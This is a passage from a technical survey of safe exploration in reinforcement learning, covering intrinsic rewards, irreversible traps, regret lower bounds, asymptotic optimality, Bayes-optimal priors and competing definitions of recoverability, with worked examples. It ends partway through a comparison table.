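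Another option is to reward control. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested several intrinsic rewards in a grid world with slippery ice and lava that ends the episode. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states in 10,000 steps, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to predict how the ice would move it. An agent rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how strongly its actions determine its next state, never died but stayed in its starting state. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, with fewer deaths and more states discovered per death than the agent rewarded for information gain alone.

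Discoveries per death is a useful measure only if the agent can start again. In a single run without resets, each agent's discoveries would have stopped at its first death. The experiment shows that a reward for control can make an agent more careful, but not how much each agent would have discovered if death had been permanent.

### Comparing policies by what they learn

Even an agent that avoids danger can lose the chance to learn something. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes comparing policies by the information they collect, using the criterion of whether someone with the records from one policy could have produced the records that another would have collected.

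The criterion starts from a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies how the environment responds to actions. The agent does not know which world is real. Its policy produces a history of actions and observations, with a different probability distribution in each world. A decoder is a rule, possibly random, that turns one history into another without knowing the real world. The error of a decoder in a given world is the total variation distance between the distribution it produces and the one it should produce:

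(1/2) × sum over histories h of |P(h) − P′(h)|

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Viteri and colleagues choose the decoder with the smallest worst-case error across worlds. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if, for any number of steps n, a long enough history from A can reproduce B's n-step history with an error as close to zero as desired. If the reverse is false, A strictly dominates B. A policy that explores at least as well as every other policy explores completely.

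Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring. If it does, it rings only once, and the agent does not know when. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark.
- In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, which partly depend on the agent's actions, but the machine never reveals whether the alarm will ring.

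The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and already knows the rule that generates the display, so an agent that inspects can simulate the display with random numbers and loses no information. An agent that plays and hears nothing for a million steps still cannot tell whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any decoder has to guess, so its error is 1/2 in at least one world. In general, if the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and more time does not reduce it.

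Viteri and colleagues then calculate which policies would maximize various intrinsic rewards in this environment.

| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | Rarely seen observations | Play, if the total covers at least 64 steps |
| Predictive Shannon and Square | Observations that are hard to predict | Play, for every discount factor |
| Empowerment | Influence over later observations | Play, with discounting or long-run averaging |
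| Information gain and Brier | Changes in beliefs about which world is real | Inspect, with any discount factor |
| Hellinger and Absolute | The same changes, measured differently | Inspect, with or without discounting |

The objectives in the first three rows fail because the display keeps producing reward after there is nothing left to learn from it. Its random outputs are varied and hard to predict, and the agent can partly control them. The objectives in the last two rows succeed because they reward only changes in beliefs, and the display causes none.

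Without discounting, information gain and the Brier reward no longer distinguish between the modes. Under the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, every policy eventually gains 2 bits of information in total. An agent in play mode that waits long enough hears any alarm that rings, so its average uncertainty tends to zero, although a later alarm is still possible at every finite time. Discounting favours inspection here because it rewards the agent for getting the answer early, but it made the trap attractive in the six-state example. Whether a designer should use discounting therefore depends on what the irreversible choice does.

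The Hellinger and Absolute rewards fail in a different example with four unknown bits. One action reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. With the Absolute reward and no discounting, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because three small changes in belief add up to more than one large change. Information gain ranks the actions correctly, giving the first 4 bits and the second 3.

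Viteri and colleagues prove that this success extends to any finite set of possible worlds, provided the agent gives each world a positive prior probability. If one policy strictly dominates another, it then has both higher undiscounted information gain and a higher Brier reward. For an infinite set of worlds, they construct a score with this property by taking a weighted average of decoding errors, but prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy.

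### An absorbing state that costs information

Viteri and colleagues also examine entropy itself, in an MDP with three states and two possible worlds. From the start state, the agent chooses TEST or RANDOM. Only TEST reveals which world the agent is in, because it leads to state x0 in one world and x1 in the other, while RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. Both x0 and x1 are absorbing, and there are no resets.

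The score is the discounted entropy of the agent's average visits. The start always has a share of 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9. TEST puts the remaining 0.9 on a single state, while RANDOM divides it into 0.45 and 0.45:

TEST: −0.1 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325

RANDOM: −0.1 × ln 0.1 − 2 × 0.45 × ln 0.45 ≈ 0.949

An agent that maximizes entropy therefore chooses RANDOM and learns nothing. The same is true for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's decoding error for the result of TEST stays at 1/2 forever, because all its later observations have the same distribution in both worlds.

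RANDOM's higher score comes entirely from averaging over runs. In any single run, the agent leaves the start and then stays in one other state forever, so both actions have a discounted entropy of 0.325. An agent scored on single runs would be indifferent between the two actions and would still have no reason to choose TEST.

Two other objectives have similar problems in five-state MDPs. The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and varied outcomes, leads an agent to take the informative action with probability only 1/3. DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need) teaches an agent several skills that lead to recognizably different states. With the best sets of skills under this objective, the agent takes the informative action at most half the time.

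The absorbing states in these examples deprive the agent of information rather than reward. In the three-state MDP, the agent loses the chance to go back and choose TEST. That MDP has no external reward, and nothing makes x0 worse than x1, so neither state is a trap in the sense of lowering the optimal gain.

Sometimes the agent loses information whatever it does. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits, and all later observations are zero. If the agent reads the first bit with probability s, its errors for the two bits are (1 − s)/2 and s/2. At least one of these is 1/4 or more, so no policy explores completely.

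The six-state example has the same difficulty if the agent does not know where "side" leads from s0, s1 and s2. All three actions lead to T, so the agent can try only one of them. The criterion also gives it no reason to avoid all three. If the agent knows that transitions are deterministic, a policy that tries everything else and then takes "side" in s0 strictly dominates one that tries the same things but settles in s3, because the agent also learns where "side" leads from s0. The comparison ignores the reward that the agent gives up to learn this.

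## Why no learner can guarantee good results when traps are unknown

A coverage score ignores reward. An agent trained on ordinary rewards instead would stay out of traps if it knew where they were. But if it has to find them by trying actions, no learning algorithm can guarantee good results. Several well-known guarantees hold only because their definition of success includes trapped agents.

### Heaven or Hell

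*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, and the first one it takes leads permanently to either Heaven or Hell. It does not know which action leads where. Heaven might give a reward of 1 at every step and Hell a reward of 0.

Now compare two environments. In the first, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In the second, it is the other way around. The first step itself pays 0 in both. Before it acts, the agent has seen nothing that could tell the environments apart, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in each. The optimal policy earns N − 1 in N steps and an agent in Hell earns nothing, so the expected regret is

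first environment: (1 − p) × (N − 1)

second environment: p × (N − 1)

The two regrets add up to N − 1, so at least one of them is (N − 1)/2 or more. (If the right first action also gives a reward of 1, the bound is N/2.) Choosing each action with equal probability makes the two regrets equal, and any other choice makes one of them larger. With ten actions, only one of which leads to Heaven, the regret is at least 0.9 × (N − 1) in at least one of the ten possible environments. More memory or computing power would not help, because the agent has no data.

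The six-state example has the same problem. If "forward" and "side" swapped their effects in s0, an agent starting there could not tell the two versions apart until it had acted. The optimal policy earns N − 3 in both versions, so any learner falls short of that by at least (N − 3)/2 in one of them.

Refusing to explore is no way out either. Suppose the agent has a safe action that pays 1/2 per step, and a door that leads permanently to Heaven or to Hell. The step through the door pays the same as the state behind it. If the agent opens the door at step k, its regret is

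(k − 1)/2 if the door leads to Heaven

(N − k + 1)/2 if it leads to Hell

The regrets in the two environments sum to N/2 for every k. They also sum to N/2 if the agent never opens the door, because it then loses N/2 if Heaven was behind it and nothing otherwise. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least N/4 in one of the two environments. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which the agent can't safely ignore or try an untried action, because it might lead to paradise or disaster.

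Guaranteeing good results therefore requires an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by whether it assumes that all errors are recoverable, gives the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, or lets the agent ask for help. Their own algorithm asks for help.

### Judging the agent from the states it has reached

Another common approach changes what the agent's reward is compared with. Plaut and colleagues make the change visible by splitting regret into two parts. Let s be the agent's state at some step and a its action, and let s′ be the state that the reference policy π would have been in at that step if it had been in control from the start. The regret is then the expected sum, over all steps, of

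[r(s′, π(s′)) − r(s, π(s))] + [r(s, π(s)) − r(s, a)]

The first bracket is the state-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's states are than those the reference policy would have reached. The second is the action-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's actions are in the states it actually reaches.

An agent that went to Hell has a state-based regret of N − 1 and an action-based regret of 0, because every action in Hell gives the same reward. A criterion that counts only action-based regret therefore gives this agent a perfect score.

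*Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* does something similar in a footnote, which points out that a learner that explores all actions will eventually reach a strongly connected part of the MDP that it cannot leave. The paper therefore assumes that the whole MDP is strongly connected, and puts the additional regret in the general case at no more than S × A, which would be 12 in the six-state example. This bound makes sense only if regret is measured against the best reward achievable in the part where the learner ends up, which is 0 if that part is T.

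### Asymptotic optimality

The same weakness affects a standard that researchers proposed for much more general environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history instead of the current state. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask that an agent eventually act optimally in every environment in a large class, such as all environments that a computer program could simulate. They measure a policy by its normalized discounted value after a history h of t − 1 steps:

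V(π, h) = (1/Γ) × E[sum over k = t, t + 1, … of γₖ × rₖ, given h]

Here γₖ is the weight of the reward at step k, and Γ is the sum of the weights from step t on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. Let V\*(h) be the highest value any policy could achieve after h. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V\*(h) − V(π, h) tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to 0, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

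Strong asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve even without traps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy achieves it in all deterministic computable environments if the weights γₖ are computable. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". But in another environment, a long enough run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less when it could have been at least 3/4.

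Later agents avoid this result by exploring at random times. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that for an agent using posterior sampling, which they call Thompson sampling, the expected difference between V\* and the agent's value tends to 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong criterion if it looks only a bounded distance ahead, but no computer could run it exactly.

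V\* and V both start from the agent's actual history, so once the agent is in T, both are 0 and so is their difference. The paper on Inq acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and receives 0 thereafter, is asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter had already noted that an agent counts as optimal after it deliberately enters an inescapable "hell", and that algorithms with PAC guarantees for arbitrary finite MDPs share the problem. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a well-known flaw.

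Asymptotic optimality is too lenient about traps because it does not penalize an agent for falling into them. It also requires the agent to explore every trap, because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* puts it, the trap "might contain hidden treasure". *AIXIjs* (2017) likewise warns that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one.

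Guarantees on regret measured from the starting point require a further assumption. Leike and colleagues obtain sublinear regret for their agent only by assuming that it can recover from its mistakes, which they call an unavoidable assumption.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about its actual environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

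The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, as it would if the agent could get near-maximal rewards forever. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill most of the period the agent cares about. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for all known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

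The theorem applies to any event, and destruction is just one example. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the following hold:

- Some recognizable situation occurs infinitely often. (A program could tell from the history whether the agent is in it.)
- Some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, causes the event with a probability above some fixed ε > 0.

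An event "becomes inaccessible" if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity with even an ε chance of causing it, however small the ε. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the result is slightly weaker because opportunities may keep occurring, though not in any fixed positive share of the time.

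Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or even that a particular person, shown the history, would say the agent had been destroyed. An agent is "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible. The word makes sense for a person or an autopilot, because either would have lost most of its ability to act if it could no longer do anything fatal. It would be odd for a chess program, which has no means of destroying itself.

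The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent only ever follows some policy from there for a given number of steps seven times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the eighth try, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, however, it keeps passing up the chance to get a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

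If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent keeps trying something that has at least an ε chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving therefore tends to 0 as the number of tries grows, as it does for a random agent near a trap.

The theorem applies to the six-state example if the reward in s3 is halved to 1/2 while the agent still considers rewards up to 1 possible. No policy then has a value above 1/2, so the No Heaven assumption holds. As long as the agent avoids T, it keeps returning to s3 or staying there. From s3, going forward and then to the side always leads to T. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try this sequence, because that is the only way to rule out that it leads to Heaven. One try traps the agent, and from then on it meets the criterion perfectly.

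This result is more troubling than the linear regret in Heaven or Hell. Sublinear regret requires an agent to do about as well as it could have done from the beginning, and agents designed for this in ergodic MDPs were already well known to fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent make the best of wherever it ends up, yet even this requirement is enough to ruin it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that an agent aim to match a mentor's performance instead, and their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor.

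### Does a good model make exploration safe?

A commenter on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, which introduced the theorem, pointed out that people explore all the time without destroying themselves. Someone who tries a new food or meets a new person has a fairly good idea of what to expect. The theorem is about agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and people know that this will not happen. An agent with a good learned model could similarly restrict itself to actions whose results are uncertain but, according to the model, not permanently harmful.

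Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still leave a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

The objection does limit the theorem. The proof needs environments in which the eighth try of a familiar action can lead to Heaven. An agent that can rule these out, for example because it knows its MDP has fixed transition probabilities, does not have to repeat everything forever. But both environments in Heaven or Hell have fixed transitions. To choose safely there, the agent needs a model that is right about an action it has never tried.

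An agent's own experience may not help it recognize traps, because an agent that is still free has never entered one and has no examples in its data. Suppose the agent in the six-state example has gone around the loop many times and has also taken "side" in s3, where this action is safe and gives a reward of 1. A model that generalizes from these data could easily predict that "side" is safe in s0 too. People choosing a new food have better evidence, since others have usually eaten it before them and a bad meal can make them ill without killing them.

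If each new action that the model classifies as safe still carries even a small fixed risk of being fatal, an agent that keeps trying new actions is certain to take a fatal one eventually. To survive indefinitely, it would have to become more cautious over time or stop trying new things, and it could then miss something valuable. A good model can make exploration much safer in practice, but the agent cannot confirm by exploring that the model is right about traps.

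### Bayes-optimality

If no agent can do well in every environment, a designer can ask for one that does well on average. A prior assigns a probability to each environment the agent might face. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected value, averaged over the prior. This standard is well defined even with traps, because every policy has such an average, and it determines how much risk the agent should take. In the door example, an agent that believes the door leads to Heaven with probability q should open it if q is above 1/2 and otherwise take the safe reward forever.

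A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore stop exploring, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. Cohen and colleagues give an example without traps. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …, and the discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a normalized value of

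0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is better than the 0.5 the agent would get without trying, so it has to explore early on. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action never gives a reward becomes 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. So the agent goes back to action 0 for good, and it won't find out even if action 1 starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

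Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when it is no longer worth the risk. Whether the agent stops at the right time depends on its prior, which can be very bad. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which departing from π very probably leads to a hell, where the reward is 0 forever.

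The construction mixes two predictions. One is the original prior's. The other is identical as long as the agent follows π, but sends it to hell as soon as it does anything else. After normalization, their weights are

ε/(1 + ε) for the original and 1/(1 + ε) for the version with hell

With ε = 0.1, the second has a weight of about 91%. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing it observes changes the weights. Departing from π has an expected value of at most 0.091, because the agent expects a 91% chance of hell and the value is never above 1. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from it, even if another policy would give it a value of 1. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, so the agent has not ruled out the true environment, but it never does the experiment that would reveal it.

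*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail. In the forum discussion, Cohen's reason for not simply recommending Bayes-optimality is also that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some such prior. Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, requiring only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. It does not help either, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

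### Priors that no agent can learn

A designer might settle for a given prior and ask whether the agent will learn which environment it is in before it loses much reward through ignorance. The usual test compares the Bayes-optimal agent with one that knows the true environment from the start. The prior is learnable if the average difference in their normalized discounted values tends to 0 as γ approaches 1 and the agent has more time to make up for the reward it lost while learning.

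Heaven or Hell fails this test if both environments are equally likely. The informed agent's value is γ, because it earns 1 at every step after the first. Any uninformed agent, whatever its algorithm, averages γ/2. The difference tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Patience doesn't close this gap, because an agent in Hell has no way to use the extra time.

Some priors with traps are learnable. If the agent could first take a harmless step and read a sign showing which action led to Heaven, it would lose only one step, and the difference would tend to 0. In general, the agent must be able to get the information it needs about irreversible actions without taking them.

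Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is also computationally hard. Even if the designer lists all the possible MDPs explicitly, approximating the best policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. One can show this by translating satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem, into a problem with traps. A logical formula made up of m clauses, each like "x or not y", is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes at least one statement in every clause true.

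Each clause stands for one possible environment, and all m environments are equally likely. In every environment, the agent goes through the variables in the same order and sets each to true or false. The first choice that satisfies the environment's clause takes the agent to a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If no choice satisfies the clause, the agent ends up in a trap where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

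Until the agent reaches the good state, it sees the same thing in every environment. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a single list of settings, and its expected gain is the share of clauses that these settings satisfy. The best gain is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise, so an algorithm that always found a policy within less than 1/m of the best gain would solve the satisfiability problem. The construction also shows that even checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard. An informed agent earns 1 forever in each environment, so this prior is learnable exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

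The trap makes the problem hard. If the last variable led back to the first instead of to the trap, the agent could set every variable to true on the first pass and to false on the second, and would have satisfied every clause by the end.

### Why optimism fails

When there are no traps, simpler methods such as posterior sampling and the optimism of UCRL2 come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour with much less computation. The agent can recover from a wrong guess, because acting on it produces the data to correct it.

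This depends on the agent still being able to use what it has learned. An optimistic agent opens the door on its first step, however unlikely Heaven is. If the door leads to Hell, the agent learns that its guess was wrong but can no longer use that information.

Posterior sampling makes the same mistake a little later. Suppose the agent believes there is a 10% chance that the door leads to Heaven, and draws a new hypothesis at every step. It opens the door as soon as it draws "Heaven", which takes 10 steps on average. It learns nothing about the door before then, so its belief stays at 10% and it is certain to open the door eventually. The table compares the regret of each rule after a large number of steps, N.

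| Rule | When it opens the door | Regret if Heaven | Regret if Hell | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | At once | 0 | N/2 | 0.45N |
| Posterior sampling | After about 10 steps | about 4.5 | about N/2 − 4.5 | about 0.45N |
| Bayes-optimality | Never | N/2 | 0 | 0.05N |
| Pessimism | Never | N/2 | 0 | 0.05N |

A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about anything untried, does as well as the Bayes-optimal agent here only because Heaven is unlikely. If the probability of Heaven were 90%, the Bayes-optimal agent would open the door at once, while the pessimistic agent would still refuse and lose 0.45N on average. The pessimistic agent would also refuse to try actions that could lose at most a few steps.

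One compromise is for the agent to be optimistic when a mistake would do little harm and pessimistic when it would do a lot. Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" takes roughly this approach, starting from actions that the agent already knows to be safe. In Heaven or Hell the agent knows of no such actions, and its two options are equally likely to be the harmful one.

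## Three definitions of recoverability

The most common assumption behind guarantees of good results is that the agent can recover from its mistakes, but researchers mean different things by "recover". It can mean returning to the state the agent left, earning as much reward per step as before, or making up most of the lost value. An agent in state T of the six-state example can do none of these, while in other models an agent can do only some of them.

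### Returning to where the agent was

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, base their definition on returning. They call an MDP ergodic if, informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The exact condition is that for every pair of states s and s′ there is a policy π with

P(the agent reaches s′, if it starts in s and follows π) = 1

This makes the MDP communicating, which is a weaker condition than the ergodicity that Mutti and colleagues assume, because ergodicity has to hold under every policy. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) gives a simple check, which is whether an agent that takes every action with positive probability in every state keeps returning to all the states. In the six-state example, this random walk fails the check because it ends in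 T and never enters U.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider full ergodicity too much to ask of a physical system, which always has some small chance of breaking. They therefore choose a home state s0 and a recall time, at which somebody ends the experiment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

P(the agent gets back to s0, if it explores until the recall and then follows the return policy) ≥ δ

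The probability also averages over the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. A helicopter that follows a δ-safe policy while learning to fly can land safely with probability δ whenever its operators call it back.

This condition applies to policies, so a policy can meet it even in an MDP that contains traps. In the six-state example, "always forward" is δ-safe for δ = 1, because the agent can get back to s0 from every state it visits. Under the uniform random policy, if the agent has a 10% chance of being recalled before each step, the probability that it is still outside T when recalled is only about 20%.

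Moldovan and Abbeel argue that one cannot define safety by labelling single states or actions as safe, because the risk also depends on how often the agent uses them. If an action breaks the agent 10% of the time and δ = 0.8, the agent may take it twice (0.9² = 0.81) but not three times (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

The return policy also has to rely only on what the agent knows. In one of their examples, the way back leads through one of two states, and the agent considers both equally likely. A way back always exists, but the agent does not know which one it is, so the definition requires a single return policy for all the possibilities. Averaging the possible transition probabilities would not be enough either. If a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked, averaging would treat it as a door that opens half the time, which an agent could get through by trying repeatedly.

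### Earning the same long-run reward

Some irreversible changes are welcome. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of mixing cream into a cup of coffee, and defines recoverability by reward instead. An MDP is recoverable in this sense if

max over states s of g\*(s) − min over states s′ of g\*(s′) = 0

In the six-state example, the difference is 1 because of T. Without T and the "side" actions that lead to it, the difference is 0, even though an agent that started in U could never return.

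The formula covers every state, including those the agent cannot reach. If U led only to itself and yielded no reward, the MDP would count as irrecoverable even without T, although an agent that starts in s0 never enters U. Restricting the formula to reachable states avoids this problem.

Recoverability also depends on what the agent can do. Dai points out that a broken glass is a permanent loss to someone who has only glue. If the agent in the six-state example had a reset action that took it from any state to s0 with zero reward, the optimal gain would be 1 even from T.

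Resets usually take time or money, so Dai counts them separately from the reward. The analysis covers MDPs in which the best policy from the starting state does not need resets, as in the six-state example. Dai's algorithm, Reset-UCRL, is a version of UCRL2 that is given the effect of a reset in advance. In Dai's reported test runs, which all used the same random seed, it earned more reward with fewer resets than two versions of UCRL2 that had to learn this effect.

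### Making up for lost value

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) consider environments in which an observation may depend on the whole history. They argue that requiring a return to the exact state is unnecessarily strong, because the agent only needs to get back to high rewards.

They compare two people. B has acted optimally from the start. A has taken k arbitrary actions and only then finds out how the environment works. The environment is "value-stable" if A can catch up with B apart from a small loss:

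P(B's reward over the next n steps − A's reward over the same steps > d(k) + n × ε) ≤ φ(n)

For every ε above zero, d(k) must grow more slowly than k, and the sum of φ(n) over all n must be finite. In the loop from s0 to s3, d(k) = 3 is enough, because A is never more than three unrewarded steps from s3. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible average reward in all of them.

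Another of their examples shows why the limit on d(k) matters. Action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives 0, except that in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. The value of s differs between environments. An agent that has taken a 1,000 times therefore needs 1,001 b's in a row to find out whether b will give a reward. It can always recover, but the reward it loses in doing so grows in proportion to k. If b never gives a reward, an agent that keeps checking has an average reward of no more than about 1/2 at the end of each check. If it stops checking, it misses the higher reward in some other environment, so no policy does well in all of them.

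Leike and colleagues use a similar idea with discounted values. They call an environment recoverable if

sup over policies π of |E[V\*(h) under π\*] − E[V\*(h) under π]| → 0 as t → ∞

Here V\*(h) is again the optimal normalized value after a history h of t − 1 steps, and π\* is the optimal policy. The formula compares the values of two agents, one that follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then acts optimally, and one that acts optimally throughout. In the six-state example, an agent that goes to the side on its first step has a V\* of 0 from then on, while an optimal agent reaches s3 after three steps and has a V\* of 1. The difference stays at 1, so the condition fails.

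Leike and colleagues' definition counts only losses that result from the agent's choices. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, its first step leads with equal probability to a region where the reward is always 1 or to one where it is always 0. The two regions have different optimal gains, so the MDP is irrecoverable by Dai's definition. But every policy has the same expected value of 0.5, so the MDP is recoverable by Leike and colleagues' definition.

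### Why a fixed discount breaks the definition

The loop from s0 to s3 is harmless, because a mistake there costs at most four steps. With a fixed discount factor, it still fails the condition that Leike and colleagues set. If γ = 0.9, the best normalized value from s3 is 1. From s0, the agent has to take three unrewarded steps first, so its best value is

0.9³ = 0.729

Being in s0 is therefore 0.271 worse than being in s3. For every late step t, some policy puts the agent in s0 at exactly that step, for example by waiting in s3 and going forward just beforehand, so the largest difference stays at 0.271 for every late t.

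With a fixed discount, the agent looks equally far ahead at every step. The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps, however long the agent has been running. Three lost steps always make up the same fraction of the remaining weight, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery to meet the condition.

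The loss does shrink if the horizon grows. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t. The table shows the effect of this weighting in the loop.

| Step t | Steps that carry 99% of the remaining weight | Cost of being in s0 instead of s3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 113 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | about 940 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | about 9,200 | 0.0015 |

With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable in their sense, even if the agent only partially observes its state.

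The failure under a fixed discount sometimes reflects a real problem. Suppose s0 had an extra action that kept the agent there with a reward of 0.2 per step. An agent with γ = 0.5 would assign a value of 0.2 to staying and 0.5³ = 0.125 to going to s3, so it would stay in s0 forever and receive 0.8 less reward per step than under the best policy. The agent isn't trapped, since it can leave at any time and the optimal gain is 1 from every state. It stays because it discounts later rewards too heavily.

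### From recoverability to sublinear regret

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does about as well as anyone could from the position it is in, which may be a trap. Recoverability ensures that this position is almost as good as any other it could have been in. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's regret then grows more slowly than the number of steps, provided that the discount meets three conditions:

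- Every step has a positive weight.
- The weights decrease over time.
- For every ε, the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

The agent must also be asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected difference between V\* and its own value tends to 0. The paper's posterior-sampling agent meets this condition.

The proof compares the agent with any competitor that started from the same point. In a recoverable environment, the best value still available to the agent eventually almost equals the best value available to the competitor. The agent achieves nearly all of this value because it is asymptotically optimal. So for any ε > 0, there is a step t0 from which the agent's discounted future reward falls short of the competitor's by less than ε.

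It remains to convert discounted rewards into a plain total. Let H be the effective horizon at step m. A lemma shows that the total shortfall over the first m steps is at most

t0 + ε × (m − t0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) × H

For example, with a million steps, ε = 0.01, t0 = 1,000 and the growing horizon from the table, the bound is about 20,400, or 2% of the steps. As m grows, the first and last terms become negligible relative to m, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The theorem does not give the size of t0, so it does not give a rate at which regret shrinks relative to the number of steps.

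*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains what goes wrong if the discount breaks one of the conditions. If some steps have no weight, or much less weight than others, the agent can make its worst mistakes on those steps with little effect on its discounted value. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, the agent may keep exploring for a fixed share of the time. A fixed γ meets all three conditions, but even the loop is not recoverable under it. To use the theorem in a weakly communicating MDP, a designer therefore needs a horizon that grows without limit, but more slowly than t.

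Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because discounting can make it optimal to enter a trap.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent takes the worse action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a million steps it makes 20 mistakes, so its regret is only 20. But with a fixed γ, each mistake lowers the normalized value by at least 1 − γ, and the mistakes never stop, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

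### A one-way door

T fails all three definitions, so it does not show how they differ. We can separate the definitions by removing T and the "side" actions that lead to it from the six-state example, then giving s3 a third action, "door", which pays 0 and leads to a new state, W. Every action in W leads back to W and pays w.

The table applies the definitions to states that the agent can reach from s0, which leaves out U. The last column assumes a growing horizon. (Leike and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1, so for w = 2 one has to halve all the rewards first, which does not affect the answer.)

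| Model | Can the agent always return to s0? | Is the optimal gain the same everywhere? | Does the loss from early mistakes shrink to 0? |
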